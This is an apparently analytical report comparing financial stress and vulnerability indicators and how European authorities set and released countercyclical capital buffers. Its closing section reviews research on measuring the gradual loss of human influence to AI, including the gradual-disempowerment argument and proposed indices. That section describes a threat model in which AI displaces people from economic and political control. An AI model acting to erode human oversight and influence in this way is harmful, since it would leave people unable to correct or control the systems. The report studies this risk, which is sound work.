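In a long lending boom, the trend gradually bends upwards to follow the data, so the gap shrinks even if lending doesn't slow. If a country's credit ratio had risen by exactly 3 points every year since records began, the trend would be the same straight line, both sums would be zero, and the gap would be zero at any level of debt. After a crash, the trend is still high from the boom while credit has fallen, so the gap is deeply negative, and a new boom can run for years before the gap turns positive.

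The ECB study notes that the gap is biased downward in long booms and depends on how many years of data a country has. Aikman and colleagues found that the US gap also gave a late warning before 2008.

### The ECB's domestic systemic risk indicator

Economists at the ECB tried to do better with two composite indices of vulnerability. *Predicting the likelihood and severity of financial crises over the medium term* (Detken, Fahr and Lang, 2018), in the bank's stability review, presented an early version that covered domestic credit, property, asset prices, external imbalances and spillovers from other countries. A year later, *Anticipating the bust*, by Lang, Izzo and colleagues, introduced a purely domestic version, the d-SRI.

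The d-SRI has six inputs. For each type of vulnerability, the economists tested many candidates and kept the one that had given the best warning on its own. Credit is the exception, with two inputs, because it has played a large part in past crises.

| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Two-year change in bank credit relative to GDP | 36% |
| Current account balance relative to GDP | 20% |
| Three-year change in house prices relative to income | 17% |
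| Three-year growth in real share prices | 17% |
| Two-year change in the debt-service ratio | 5% |
| Two-year growth in real total credit | 5% |

The debt-service ratio is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments. A regression sets the weights to maximise the quality of the warning, with a minimum of 5 per cent for each input. The last two inputs are at this minimum, so they are probably in the index because the economists wanted these risks represented, not because the data justified including them.

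The method subtracts the median from each input, divides by the standard deviation, and takes a weighted sum of the results. Suppose bank credit growth is 2 standard deviations above its median and house prices are 1.5 above theirs. Shares are at their median, and the other three inputs are each 1 standard deviation on the risky side, which for the current account presumably means a deficit. The index is then 0.36 × 2 + 0.17 × 1.5 + (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05) × 1 = 1.275.

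The median and the standard deviation are calculated from all countries and years together, whereas the CISS and the American heatmaps compare an indicator only with its own past. A country whose bank credit rises by 10 points of GDP every two years will therefore keep a high score, because it is compared with calmer countries. One could infer that comparing countries might also reveal a slow decline in human influence that would be missed by comparing each country only with its own past, as long as the decline did not proceed at the same pace everywhere. The drawback is that this method assumes the same numbers mean the same thing in every country. A ten-point rise may be dangerous where households are indebted but harmless where a small banking system is catching up.

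Lang and colleagues tested the d-SRI on 22 countries (the euro area countries, Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom) from 1970 to 2016. Eighteen of them had at least one relevant crisis. On average, the d-SRI rose above normal four to five years before a crisis. The change in bank credit, its most important input, tended to accelerate about five years before a crisis and peak one or two years before it. The d-SRI gave better warnings than the credit-to-GDP gap, both in the data used to build it and in data held back for testing. Simple two- or three-year changes in credit did at least as well as the gap, which suggests that the elaborate trend used to calculate the gap adds little.

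Higher values of the indicator before a crisis also went with deeper falls in GDP (a correlation of −0.67). This accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation in severity (0.67² ≈ 0.45), in a sample with few crises. A supervisor could use the indicator to tell a dangerous boom from a moderate one, but not to predict how deep a particular recession will be.

The results may overstate the indicator's performance. The economists seem to have chosen its inputs using the full sample, which includes 2008. Macrosynergy reports that the results hold up when the economists recalculate the weights and scaling with only the data available at each date, but this does not remove hindsight from the choice of inputs. The test also leaves out crises of purely foreign origin. That is fair for an indicator of domestic risk, but supervisors would also want warning of a crisis that spreads from their country's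 trading partners.

### Missed crises and false alarms

The d-SRI performs better than the gap, but to decide how far to trust it, an official also needs to know how often it misses crises and how often it gives false alarms. Both rates depend on the threshold she sets for a warning. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 country-years with 25 crises, where a warning counts as correct in any of the three years before a crisis, a warning would be correct in 75 country-years and false in the other 925.

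| Warning level | Crisis ahead, no warning | Warning, no crisis ahead | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 of 75 | 185 of 925 | 24% |
| High | 30 of 75 | 74 of 925 | 38% |

At the low level, the indicator detects 80 per cent of the dangerous years and gives false alarms in 20 per cent of the others. Three quarters of its warnings are still false, because years without a crisis ahead are much more common. The higher level removes more than half of the false alarms but doubles the number of dangerous years without a warning. A better indicator improves the trade-off between missed crises and false alarms but cannot eliminate it. Which level is right depends on how much damage a crisis does compared with an unnecessary precaution. The ECB study's figures for output losses differ widely, averaging 8 per cent of GDP for systemic crises in the EU and 23 per cent for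 banking crises worldwide.

Error rates also depend on who decides what counts as a crisis, because the same reading can be a correct detection under one list of crises and a false alarm under another. Chavleishvili and Kremer compare three well-known lists for the United States. Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia record a banking crisis when they see severe distress together with large policy interventions. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff add up five yes-or-no judgements about banks, currencies, debt and inflation. Christina and David Romer read the OECD's half-yearly economic reports and score distress from 0 to 15. The American CISS was high in several episodes that none of the three lists includes.

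Stress indices have been poor early-warning indicators. The best index in the banking-crisis model by Arrigoni and colleagues was associated with crises only one quarter ahead, when a crisis may effectively have begun already. Holló and colleagues suggest that the stress index could instead replace the yes-or-no list of crises as what early-warning models try to predict. A model could then distinguish severe crises from mild ones and would not need exact starting dates.

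Other models combine stress and vulnerability. According to Chavleishvili and Kremer, the CISS is useful for looking ahead when combined with GDP growth and a measure of the financial cycle. The ECB has applied a quantile model of this type to geopolitical and trade risks. The model estimates a range of outcomes, rather than a single forecast, for GDP, the systemic risk indicator and the CISS two, four and six quarters after a shock.

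Machine learning can combine indicators more flexibly, but it still has few crises to learn from. A model that can represent thousands of patterns will find many that fit 18 crisis countries, especially since so many of their crises were part of the same wave around 2008. Text is more promising because it adds new information. A special feature in the ECB's May 2026 stability review uses AI tools to measure sentiment about financial stability, which researchers previously measured with word lists. If the text is news, though, Danielsson's point about front pages applies again, because reporters mostly describe trouble once it is visible.

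### Readings from 2007 to 2026

The episodes since 2007 differ so much that a single verdict on stress indices would be misleading. The table shows index readings from several of these episodes. Positive values of the St. Louis and OFR indices mean above-average stress, but the scales are not comparable across indices.

| Date | Index | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | CISS | 0.08 |
| September 2008 | CISS | 0.71 |
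| December 2008 | CISS | 0.84 |
| 20 March 2020 | St. Louis, original and version 2 | −0.1 and 5.8 |
| Late April 2025 | CISS, older weekly version | 0.12 |
| Late April 2025 | OFR | 0.21 |
| 27 February 2026 | St. Louis, version 4 | −0.44 |
| 27 March 2026 | St. Louis, version 4 | −0.18 |
| 17 April 2026 | St. Louis, version 4 | −0.76 |
| 22 April 2026 | OFR | −2.13 |

In April 2025 the American government announced higher tariffs on most of its trading partners. Cbonds' *Euro area* page gives a CISS of 0.1167 for 25 April, about a third of the level that Holló and colleagues associate with economic damage, though the peak may have come earlier in the month. In the ECB's data for 2 May, shares and financial intermediaries contributed about 0.08 each, but low correlations between the five segments lowered the index by 0.146, more than its entire value a week earlier. YCharts' *OFR Financial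 Stress Index (I:OFRFSI)* shows the global index slightly above average at about the same time.

The war in the Middle East that began on 28 February 2026 produced even less stress by these measures. *Indikatoren zur Risikolage im Finanzsystem* (2026), a chartbook from the Bankenverband, the association of private German banks, described the CISS as still low the day before the war began. The St. Louis index rose during the first month of the war but stayed below average, and by 17 April it had fallen to −0.76 (FRED). This reading was lower than any in the five weeks before the war, according to Convex Trade's *Financial Stress Index (StL)*, a page that republishes the data.

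Officials were much more worried than the indices suggested. AFP's *Mideast war could spark financial system stress* (2026) reported that on 26 March the ECB's vice-president, Luis de Guindos, said the conflict could expose connected vulnerabilities and "cause systemic stress". The ESRB's assessment for March put a disorderly market correction in its highest risk category, although it found that the financial system had been resilient. In May the ECB called the market adjustment orderly and the widening of credit spreads short-lived, but considered share prices stretched and the risks underestimated. In June Bankenverband saw persistent uncertainty in financial markets.

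Low stress was consistent with these warnings. The index measured how markets were coping with the war, and they were coping well. The officials were concerned about what could happen if the war lasted longer than investors expected. The absence of a crash by spring does not prove them wrong, since an event with a 20 per cent probability fails to occur four times out of five. Vulnerability warnings are therefore harder to evaluate than a stress index, which analysts can check against events within days.

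### Readings include the rescue

All of these readings describe markets after governments and central banks have intervened, or after investors have come to expect them to. Chavleishvili and Kremer write that a stress index measures stress net of the impact of policy. The same value can therefore come from a mild shock that markets absorbed by themselves or from a severe one that a large rescue contained.

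The clearest case is the pandemic, when the CISS fell back in April 2020 while the economy was collapsing. Chavleishvili and Kremer attribute this to banks having become more resilient since 2008 and to forceful support from governments, central banks and supervisors. They estimate that finance contributed little to the 2020 recession, but this does not show that finance would have contributed little without that support.

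Stress indices can also rise when governments withdraw support that investors expected. The CISS reached its 2008 maximum in November, when the American government abandoned its plan to buy bad assets from banks. Investors had counted on the purchases, and that expectation had held stress down. Support came faster in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday and the American authorities guaranteed all its deposits by Sunday evening. A weekly index for the following Friday could measure only the fear that remained after the guarantee.

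Chavleishvili and Kremer think it may be possible to estimate what the index would have been without intervention. This would require a model of how investors behave when no help is coming, and recent crises offer little evidence on that. Intervention biases lists of crises in the opposite direction. Laeven and Valencia count large interventions as part of the evidence for a crisis, so a rescue that keeps a stress index low can help put the same episode on their list.

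Successful policy can also make early-warning indicators look less accurate. If officials respond to a warning by making banks hold more capital, and this prevents a crisis, the warning counts as a false alarm in later tests of the indicator.

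## How do authorities use the two instruments when they decide?

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that authorities require banks to hold while risks build, and that they release when stress arrives. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners, so it absorbs losses first. Authorities set the buffer as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones.

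Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and €12 billion of capital, and must hold capital equal to 11 per cent of those assets plus a buffer of 1 per cent. In a recession it loses €1 billion. To meet the 12 per cent requirement with the remaining €11 billion, it has to cut its risk-weighted assets to about €92 billion, which means turning borrowers away when they most need credit. If the authority releases the buffer, €11 billion is enough to support the original €100 billion.

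Denmark's buffer went through a full cycle in about six years. According to the ESRB's *A Review of Macroprudential Policy in the EU in 2019* (2020), Danish banks had to hold 0.5 per cent from the end of March 2019 and 1 per cent from the end of September, and the authorities had announced 2 per cent for the end of 2020. They cut the rate to zero in March 2020, when the pandemic arrived. By June 2025 it stood at 2.5 per cent, and Denmark's Systemic Risk Council, which recommends the rate, advised keeping it there. In such a cycle, officials draw on slow vulnerability indicators when they raise the buffer and on fast stress indicators when they release it, but they make both decisions by judgement.

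### The Basel buffer guide

The usual starting point for an increase is a formula from the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010). The committee, which sets international standards for banks, converts the credit-to-GDP gap into a buffer rate:

buffer = 0, if the gap is 2 percentage points or less

buffer = 0.3125 × gap − 0.625, if the gap is between 2 and 10

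buffer = 2.5 per cent, if the gap is 10 or more

In the first quarter of 2006, British households and firms owed £1,708 billion, and annual output was £1,271 billion. The credit ratio was therefore 134.3 per cent. Its long-run trend was 128.1 per cent, so the gap was 6.2 percentage points and the guide was 0.3125 × 6.2 − 0.625 = 1.31 per cent. EU law sets buffer rates in steps of 0.25 percentage points, so an authority that followed the guide would have chosen 1.25 per cent.

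| Quarter | British credit gap (points) | Buffer guide |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 2004 Q3 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006 Q1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2006 Q2 | 9.7 | 2.41% |
| 2007 Q3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

Banks get up to a year to meet an increase in the buffer, so the Basel Committee wanted a lower threshold that the gap would cross at least two to three years before a crisis. It set the upper threshold so that the buffer would reach its maximum before major crises. The timing would have been good in Britain, where the committee dates the crisis to the third quarter of 2007. Even with a year's delay, banks would have held a buffer of about 2.4 per cent by then. But this is not an independent test, because the committee chose the thresholds using data that included the same crisis.

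The guide would have been useless for deciding when to release the buffer. In early 2009 British output was shrinking while recorded credit was still growing, so the gap widened to 23.8 points. An authority that followed the formula would have kept the maximum requirement in the middle of the recession.

### Different indicators for each phase

The ESRB's *Guidance for setting countercyclical buffer rates* (2014) has two lists of indicators, one for building up the buffer and one for deciding whether to maintain, reduce or release it.

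| Decision | Indicators in addition to the credit gap |
|---|---|
| Build up | Overvalued property; credit growth; external imbalances; the strength of banks' balance sheets; private debt burdens; signs that investors underprice risk; models that combine these with the gap |
| Maintain, reduce or release | Stress in bank funding markets; general systemic stress, for which the ESRB names the CISS as an example |

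The ESRB based the second list on evidence that market prices had given the best signal that risks were materialising in most member states. It conceded that few of these series go back far enough, so the evidence is weaker than for the build-up. It recommends using more judgement for the release than for the increases.

The Basel Committee compared possible release indicators in 2010, and most had serious faults. Property and share prices tend to return towards their trends well before a crisis, so using them would have released the buffer too early. Bad loans sometimes rise too slowly and then stay high for years. In Britain and Spain, inflation-adjusted credit initially grew faster after the crisis began. The spread between interbank rates and expected overnight rates signalled the start of that crisis perfectly, but the data covered no other crisis. Corporate bond spreads jumped after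 the technology boom of 2000, although no systemic banking crisis followed, and gave no sign of particular trouble in the American banking crisis of 1988.

Market stress indicators are still a sensible choice for deciding when to release a buffer, because a release doesn't need a forecast. Cuts take effect immediately, so a coincident indicator can be early enough to guide them. It is too late for increases, which require up to a year's notice.

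The ESRB says the speed of the release should depend on why risks are falling. It recommends a prompt release if losses are arriving, but a gradual one may be better if a lending boom is fading harmlessly. In either case, the authority should announce a period in which it does not expect to raise the rate again, because banks that expect a quick reversal have little reason to use the capital.

### March 2020

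The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was among the first to act. On 9 March it cut the British buffer from 1 per cent to zero with immediate effect and cancelled a planned rise to 2 per cent. The Bank's *Financial Policy Summary and Record* (2020) estimates that this released £23 billion of capital, enough to support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses, or 13 times banks' net lending to them in 2019. The committee expected to keep the rate at zero for at least a year, so that no increase would take effect before March 2022. It gave the expected economic disruption as its reason, and the summary cites no stress index.

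The Irish decision came on 18 March and made more use of a stress index. De Nora, O'Brien and O'Brien (2020), in *Releasing the CCyB to support the economy in a time of stress*, explain that Ireland's central bank uses credit, property prices and risk appetite to judge whether risk is building up. These data arrive late and can mislead once a crisis has begun, so when deciding whether to release the buffer, the bank also considers market stress and expectations about the economy. In March 2020 its composite index showed far more stress than around the Brexit referendum. Its economists put the rise in the index since the end of February into a statistical model, which pointed to falls in lending and house prices.

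Even so, the index was not decisive. De Nora and colleagues write that authorities usually have to weigh the need to release a buffer promptly against the risk of reacting to market volatility that soon passes. Ireland's central bank chose a full release because measures against the virus were clearly going to cause severe economic damage. The cut from 1 per cent to zero made €940 million available to the banks. Ireland had introduced the buffer only eight months earlier, in July 2019.

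According to the ESRB, 12 of the 14 European countries that had a positive buffer or had announced one had loosened their policy by 31 March.

| Country | Rate before the decision | Planned rate | Response by 31 March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2.5% | — | Full release |
| Iceland | 2% | — | Full release |
| United Kingdom | 1% | 2% | Full release |
| Denmark | 1% | 2% | Full release |
| Ireland, Lithuania | 1% | — | Full release |
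| France | 0.25% | 0.5% | Full release |
| Belgium | 0% | 0.5% | Cancelled the increase |
| Germany | 0% | 0.25% | Cancelled the increase |
| Norway | 2.5% | — | Partial release |
| Czech Republic | 1.75% | — | Partial release |
| Bulgaria | 0.5% | 1.5% | Partial loosening |

Hong Kong also lowered its countercyclical buffer rate (Risk.net, *Six countries slash countercyclical buffers*). In April the ECB (2020) reported that euro area authorities had freed more than €20 billion of capital by reducing this and other buffers. That was roughly as much as Britain released through its countercyclical buffer alone.

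It is hard to tell how much the releases helped. A later evaluation by the Basel Committee found that temporary cuts in capital requirements supported lending during the pandemic, but found weaker evidence for the countercyclical buffer. The committee suggests this may be because so few countries had used it. Governments were also guaranteeing loans and central banks were offering cheap funding, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of a 1 per cent buffer.

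### Guided discretion or a fixed trigger?

Officials in all these countries used guided discretion, which the ECB (2019) describes as calculating a guide from risk indicators and then applying judgement, using other data and qualitative assessments. EU authorities must publish the guide every quarter and explain how they reached their decision. They may set a rate of zero when the guide is at its maximum, or the reverse.

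A fixed trigger would be more predictable. Banks plan their capital well ahead, and a bank that knows the rule can work out what it will have to hold. A fixed trigger would also counter officials' reluctance to raise the buffer in a boom, when lenders and borrowers are doing well and both would start paying for it immediately. The benefit is a milder crisis at some unknown date, and if the policy works, people may conclude that it was never necessary.

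The main argument against a trigger is that the indicator may be wrong. In 2019 the credit gap was still negative in most EU countries, partly because long lending booms had pushed up the trend it is measured against. Strictly following the Basel guide would therefore have kept most buffers at zero. Several countries had capital to release in March 2020 only because their authorities had overridden the guide, some despite deeply negative gaps.

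A trigger for releasing the buffers could also have failed. The original St. Louis index was still slightly below its average on 20 March 2020, after Britain and Ireland had cut their buffers to zero. A trigger's inputs can also disappear. In 2014 the ESRB's example of a funding-stress indicator was a spread based on LIBOR, which no longer exists. Officials with discretion could switch to another measure, but a fixed rule would have needed an amendment.

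People can also manipulate an indicator once money depends on it. The Basel Committee raised this concern about surveys of credit conditions, because the lenders who answer them may have an interest in the result. For the buffer guide, it chose a broad measure of credit that includes bonds and loans from non-banks, so moving a loan out of the banking system doesn't lower the reading.

Officials face different pressures in the build-up and release phases. In March 2020 banks, borrowers and governments all had reasons to want a release, and authorities acted within weeks without a trigger. A rule would be more useful in the build-up, when almost everybody would prefer to wait, but the standard rule would have performed badly in that phase in 2019.

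### Did authorities wait too long?

Lagaria (2021) finds in *Releasable and Non-Releasable Capital Buffers in the European Union* that a "general inaction bias" prevailed among EU countries before the pandemic. The ESRB's review for 2019 offers some support. Seventeen of the 31 countries it covers kept their buffers at zero and announced no change, although bank lending was growing by more than 4 per cent a year in most member states. Countries with similar credit growth often made opposite choices.

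The inactive countries may not have been negligent. The ESRB mentions other possible reasons for their inaction, including differences in economic conditions, national frameworks, and views on when to start. A country with a negative credit gap could also point out that the official guide was zero.

Commercial property is a clearer case. The available price data pointed to significant misalignment in almost all countries that had them, yet only Hungary took a new measure in 2019. The ESRB urged the affected countries to consider doing more. Poor data probably explain part of the delay, but they also give authorities a reason to act before they are certain.

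The Netherlands started too late to increase the capital behind its banks' mortgages before the pandemic. In 2019 the ESRB recommended that the country address vulnerabilities in its housing market. On 17 December the Dutch central bank decided to set a minimum for the risk weights that banks apply to mortgages, which would have increased the capital behind them. It planned to adopt the measure by the end of March 2020 but postponed it on 17 March because of the pandemic.

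### Buffers for normal times

The buffer was designed to grow during a credit boom and absorb losses when the boom ended. The pandemic exposed a gap in this design, because the shock did not come from a credit boom, and countries that had seen no reason to build a buffer had nothing to release.

Many authorities have since decided to require some capital before any boom is visible. They call this a positive neutral buffer, meaning a rate above zero when risks are neither low nor high. Before the pandemic, the Bank of England already had in mind a standard rate of around 2 per cent for such times. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) reports that a growing number of countries have adopted the approach since 2017. In a joint report on European practice in January 2025, the ECB and the ESRB suggested clarifying the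 EU framework so that authorities could use the buffer more flexibly and proactively.

Denmark's Systemic Risk Council (2020) similarly concluded that a buffer must be large enough to make a difference when authorities release it. In *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, it argues for starting to build the buffer early because data lag behind events, so officials may not notice growing risks in time. Banks' right to a long notice period adds to the delay.

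A standing buffer makes the system less dependent on early warnings. Officials don't have to identify a boom before they require the first 1 or 2 per cent, and need vulnerability indicators only to decide whether to go higher. They still need to recognise stress quickly, and more capital now depends on that judgement. Banks also have to hold the extra capital in safe years, and the Basel Committee expects higher buffers to raise the cost of credit.

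The change has not added much to European capital requirements overall. According to the ESRB's annual report for 2025, countercyclical buffers have grown since the pandemic, but systemic risk buffers, which many countries use against structural risks, have fallen by a similar amount.

### Warnings, recommendations and "act or explain"

The ESRB cannot set any country's buffer. If it considers a risk serious, it can issue a warning, or a recommendation that also calls for particular action. In 2019 it examined house prices, household debt and lending standards across Europe. It then sent recommendations to Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden, and warnings to the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland and Norway. Norway and Sweden both raised their countercyclical buffers to 2.5 per cent that year, so the board evidently did not think a high general buffer was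 enough to address housing risks.

Recommendations are not binding, but recipients must act on them or explain why they haven't. The procedure in the ESRB's 2014 recommendation is typical. National authorities report what they have done and how well it has worked, and explain any delay or departure from the guidance. The ESRB's secretariat checks the reports. The General Board, the ESRB's decision-making body, then judges whether an authority that has not followed the recommendation has adequately justified this. The first reports were due in June 2016, and further reports are due every three years.

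The legal news site JD Supra reports that every authority was fully or largely compliant with the 2014 recommendation in the ESRB's second assessment. But the recommendation covers how authorities calculate, publish and explain, and does not prescribe a rate, so a country could comply fully and keep its buffer at zero for years. "Act or explain" is useful because it makes inaction visible and forces somebody to defend it, but it does not guarantee action.

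The ECB has a stronger remedy within the euro area, where it can impose a higher requirement than the national authority has chosen. It cannot impose a lower one, which fits the view that authorities are more likely to do too little in good times than too much.

The ESRB also makes recommendations to other bodies. Its annual report describes one on stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency), covering schemes in which companies inside and outside the EU jointly issue the same token. The ESRB asked the European Commission either to treat these schemes as not permitted under current rules or to develop safeguards.

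### Towards a system-wide assessment

In June 2025, following a report by a high-level group on the ESRB's future, the ESRB's General Board agreed to assess risks across the whole financial system more consistently. It wants to examine activities as well as types of firm, because an activity such as leveraged investment can cause similar trouble whether a bank or a fund does it. The ESRB also decided to develop a top-down stress test, in which the authority estimates the effects of a hypothetical shock with its own model instead of asking each firm to calculate them. The test will build on an ECB model of the links between parts of the system.

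A stress test of this kind could estimate in advance losses that neither instrument shows. A dashboard might show that funds are highly leveraged and that banks lend to them, but not how much the banks would lose if the funds had to sell. The CISS would register the sales only after they had moved markets. The stress test's estimate would depend on its assumptions about who sells what, and the ESRB is still developing the tool.

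The board also plans to regularly use what it calls macroprudential stance, which compares the risks in a country with the policies already in place. Plain indicators do not take those policies into account. Household debt of 120 per cent of income, for example, is less worrying where banks have large buffers and strict lending limits than where they have neither. One tool for assessing stance is a growth-at-risk model, which estimates how badly economic growth could turn out in an unfavourable case.

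The stability reports of the ECB and the Federal Reserve combine the two kinds of evidence mostly in prose. In May 2026 the ECB found that the market adjustment had been orderly, which is a judgement about stress, and warned that share prices were stretched, which is a judgement about vulnerability. Neither institution used a formula to combine calm markets and high valuations into a single verdict.

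### Was the division of labour planned?

The documents suggest that authorities planned the division of tasks but mostly developed the instruments separately. In 2010, two years before Holló and colleagues published the CISS, the Basel Committee distinguished indicators for building up the buffer from indicators for releasing it. It examined individual market spreads as possible release indicators, but no composite stress index. The EU regulation of 2010 required the ESRB to develop a dashboard as part of its general monitoring. In 2014 the ESRB gave the CISS a role in releasing the buffer. Its recommendation does not mention the dashboard, even though the dashboard contains the CISS, the credit gap and several other indicators from the two lists.

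The American OFR came closer to designing the two instruments together, with its vulnerabilities monitor and stress index, but it kept only the index after 2019. European authorities use the two together mainly when they decide on the buffer, and they have to explain in public how they weighed them.

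## How has loss of human influence been measured so far?

Work on measuring the loss of human influence to AI has so far consisted mostly of arguments and proposals, and the large data sets come from conversations with a single chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. Analysts can check a financial stress index against September 2008 or March 2020, but researchers have no past episode against which to check a measure of lost human influence.

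### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what keeps economies, governments and cultures serving people fairly well. Part of their answer is that people deliberately control these systems, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The rest is that these systems depend on people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a song or a political idea dies out if nobody repeats it. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

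AI weakens institutions' need for people. If a machine does a job better or more cheaply, an employer who keeps human staff falls behind one who doesn't, and ministries and media companies face similar pressures. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. For example, a state that depends on taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue comes from the profits of AI companies, that reason weakens, even though the citizens can still vote.

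Losses in one area then speed up losses in the others. A company that earns money by replacing workers can spend some of it on lobbying and advertising. Friendlier laws and attitudes make it easier to replace more workers. According to the newsletter *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, companies are already turning their economic interest in AI into political influence. People are doing this for their own reasons, without help from AI lobbyists. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process could end with people unable to command resources or affect outcomes.

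How bad a loss of human influence would be depends on whether people could undo it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve the term "permanent human disempowerment" for a loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course that people have no realistic way to restore, even if they live in comfort. By this definition, people who hand a great many decisions to AI are not permanently disempowered as long as they can still replace the systems and revise the arrangement. A good measure would therefore have to cover both how much people delegate to AI and their ability to reverse it.

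### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed they were losing influence, they would need working tools to stop it. Voters could use the state to protect wages, but the companies replacing workers would be using their money to influence the state and public opinion. People also can't rely on one part of society to check another, because all the parts are under pressure at once. This argument establishes only that correction could fail, not that it would.

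Owning capital is another way people might keep their influence, since the returns go to capital if AI does the work, but most people own very little of it. Shares also have value only to the extent that courts and governments enforce shareholders' rights, and people's property becomes less secure if the state no longer depends on its citizens.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader criticism that gradual scenarios are technologically deterministic, meaning that they treat technology as the driving force and leave people to adapt to it. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but Jedlička objects that all of them make matters worse, whereas in reality people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and counter-movements, and fight. Jedlička cites the historian Roland, who wrote that a new technology opens a door but people decide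 whether to walk through it.

The criticism identifies a real gap, because an argument that society will slide towards disaster should explain why opposition would fail. But Jedlička does not show that opposition would succeed, only that more futures are possible than the scenarios allow. An index should therefore count resistance as well as adoption. If it recorded every new use of AI but ignored strikes, bans and court rulings, it would have the bias Jedlička describes.

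Jedlička also points out that a description can change what it describes. If customers believe that a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, a widely read index of lost influence might lead people to resist, which would lower the index, or to conclude that resistance is pointless.

### The metrics of 2025

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate metrics for the three systems they discuss.

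| System | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; an AI share of GDP, separate from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; AI spending without human supervision; the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries |
| Culture | The proportion of widely consumed content that AI mainly creates; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; changes in how culture spreads |
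| State | The complexity of legislation, as a rough sign that people can no longer understand it; the role of AI in law, policymaking and security; how far democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |

Only a few of the metrics in the table are ready to use. Statistical offices already publish labour's share of GDP, but it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker trade unions. Laws also get longer without AI. The most direct metric, the effect of democratic mechanisms on outcomes, is the hardest to quantify.

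Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack external reference points for judging how well these systems serve people. Researchers can't tell whether an economy has drifted away from what people want without knowing what people want. The usual evidence is what people buy, how they vote and what they say in surveys, but the systems being judged influence all three.

The paper also leaves open how to tell helpful augmentation from harmful displacement, where the tipping points are, and which remedies work. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still called for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. It suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting might eventually detect the process early, once the concept is clearer.

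### The AI Power Disparity Index

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose a composite index of who holds power over whom in AI. They hope it will shape policy as the Human Development Index did, by giving officials and journalists a simple measure to follow. The index is still only a concept. Kim and colleagues have developed a theoretical framework, which is the first of ten steps for building an index in a handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

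The framework comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who treated power as a relation between two actors. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. For each pair of actors, the index would record six things:

- **Bases:** the resources A could use, such as data, money or legal authority.
- **Means:** what A does with them, such as passing a law.
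- **Scope:** which of B's actions A can affect.
- **Degree:** how much A changes the probability of each action.
- **Cost to A** of exerting influence.
- **Cost to B** of complying or refusing.

Suppose a company has a 30 per cent probability of publishing its safety tests without a new law and a 90 per cent probability with it. The government's degree of power over that action is then 60 percentage points. Kim and colleagues start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Four groups have 12 one-way relations, each with six dimensions, which makes 72 entries. Separating large companies from start-ups would add more.

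Experts would fill in those entries. Kim and colleagues recommend the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own, repeating this until the answers settle. Anonymity matters because the participants hold power over one another. An academic whose laboratory depends on a company's grants may not want to contradict the company's representative in a meeting.

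The finished index would have a power profile for each group, a set of numbers for each pair and a written report. Kim and colleagues are wary of adding everything up, because an advantage in money and an advantage in legal authority may have no common unit. Sienicki and Sienicki have the same problem defining a gap between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to control it. They write the gap as a subtraction, but concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure and that the formula is only conceptual shorthand.

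Kim and colleagues acknowledge that any number simplifies and that the indicators will be imperfect proxies. For example, a count of press releases is a poor measure of who sets the political agenda. A more serious problem for monitoring human influence is that the index would compare groups of people with one another. If companies, ministries, universities and charities all handed their decisions to AI at the same pace, the disparities between them might not change. The index could also rise sharply because a few executives had gained power, with no loss of human influence overall. It would be useful for tracking concentration of power, which is a different danger from gradual disempowerment, though each could make the other worse.

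### Counting the coalitions that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) address loss of human influence more directly in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, whatever everybody else wants. It is minimal if it would lose that power as soon as any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who belongs to them.

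A hypothetical five-person committee that decides by majority illustrates the three metrics. Any three members can settle a matter, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three people from five. The five groups of four and the full committee can also settle a matter, which brings the number of decisive coalitions to 16.

| Committee | Decisive coalitions | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Human share of places in minimal coalitions |
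|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 16 | 10 | 3 | 100% |
| Three people, after two seats are cut | 4 | 3 | 2 | 100% |
| Three people and two AI systems | 16 | 10 | 3 | 60% |
| Two people and three AI systems | 16 | 10 | 3 | 40% |
| Five people who choose from an AI system's shortlist | 16 | 10 | 3 | 100% |

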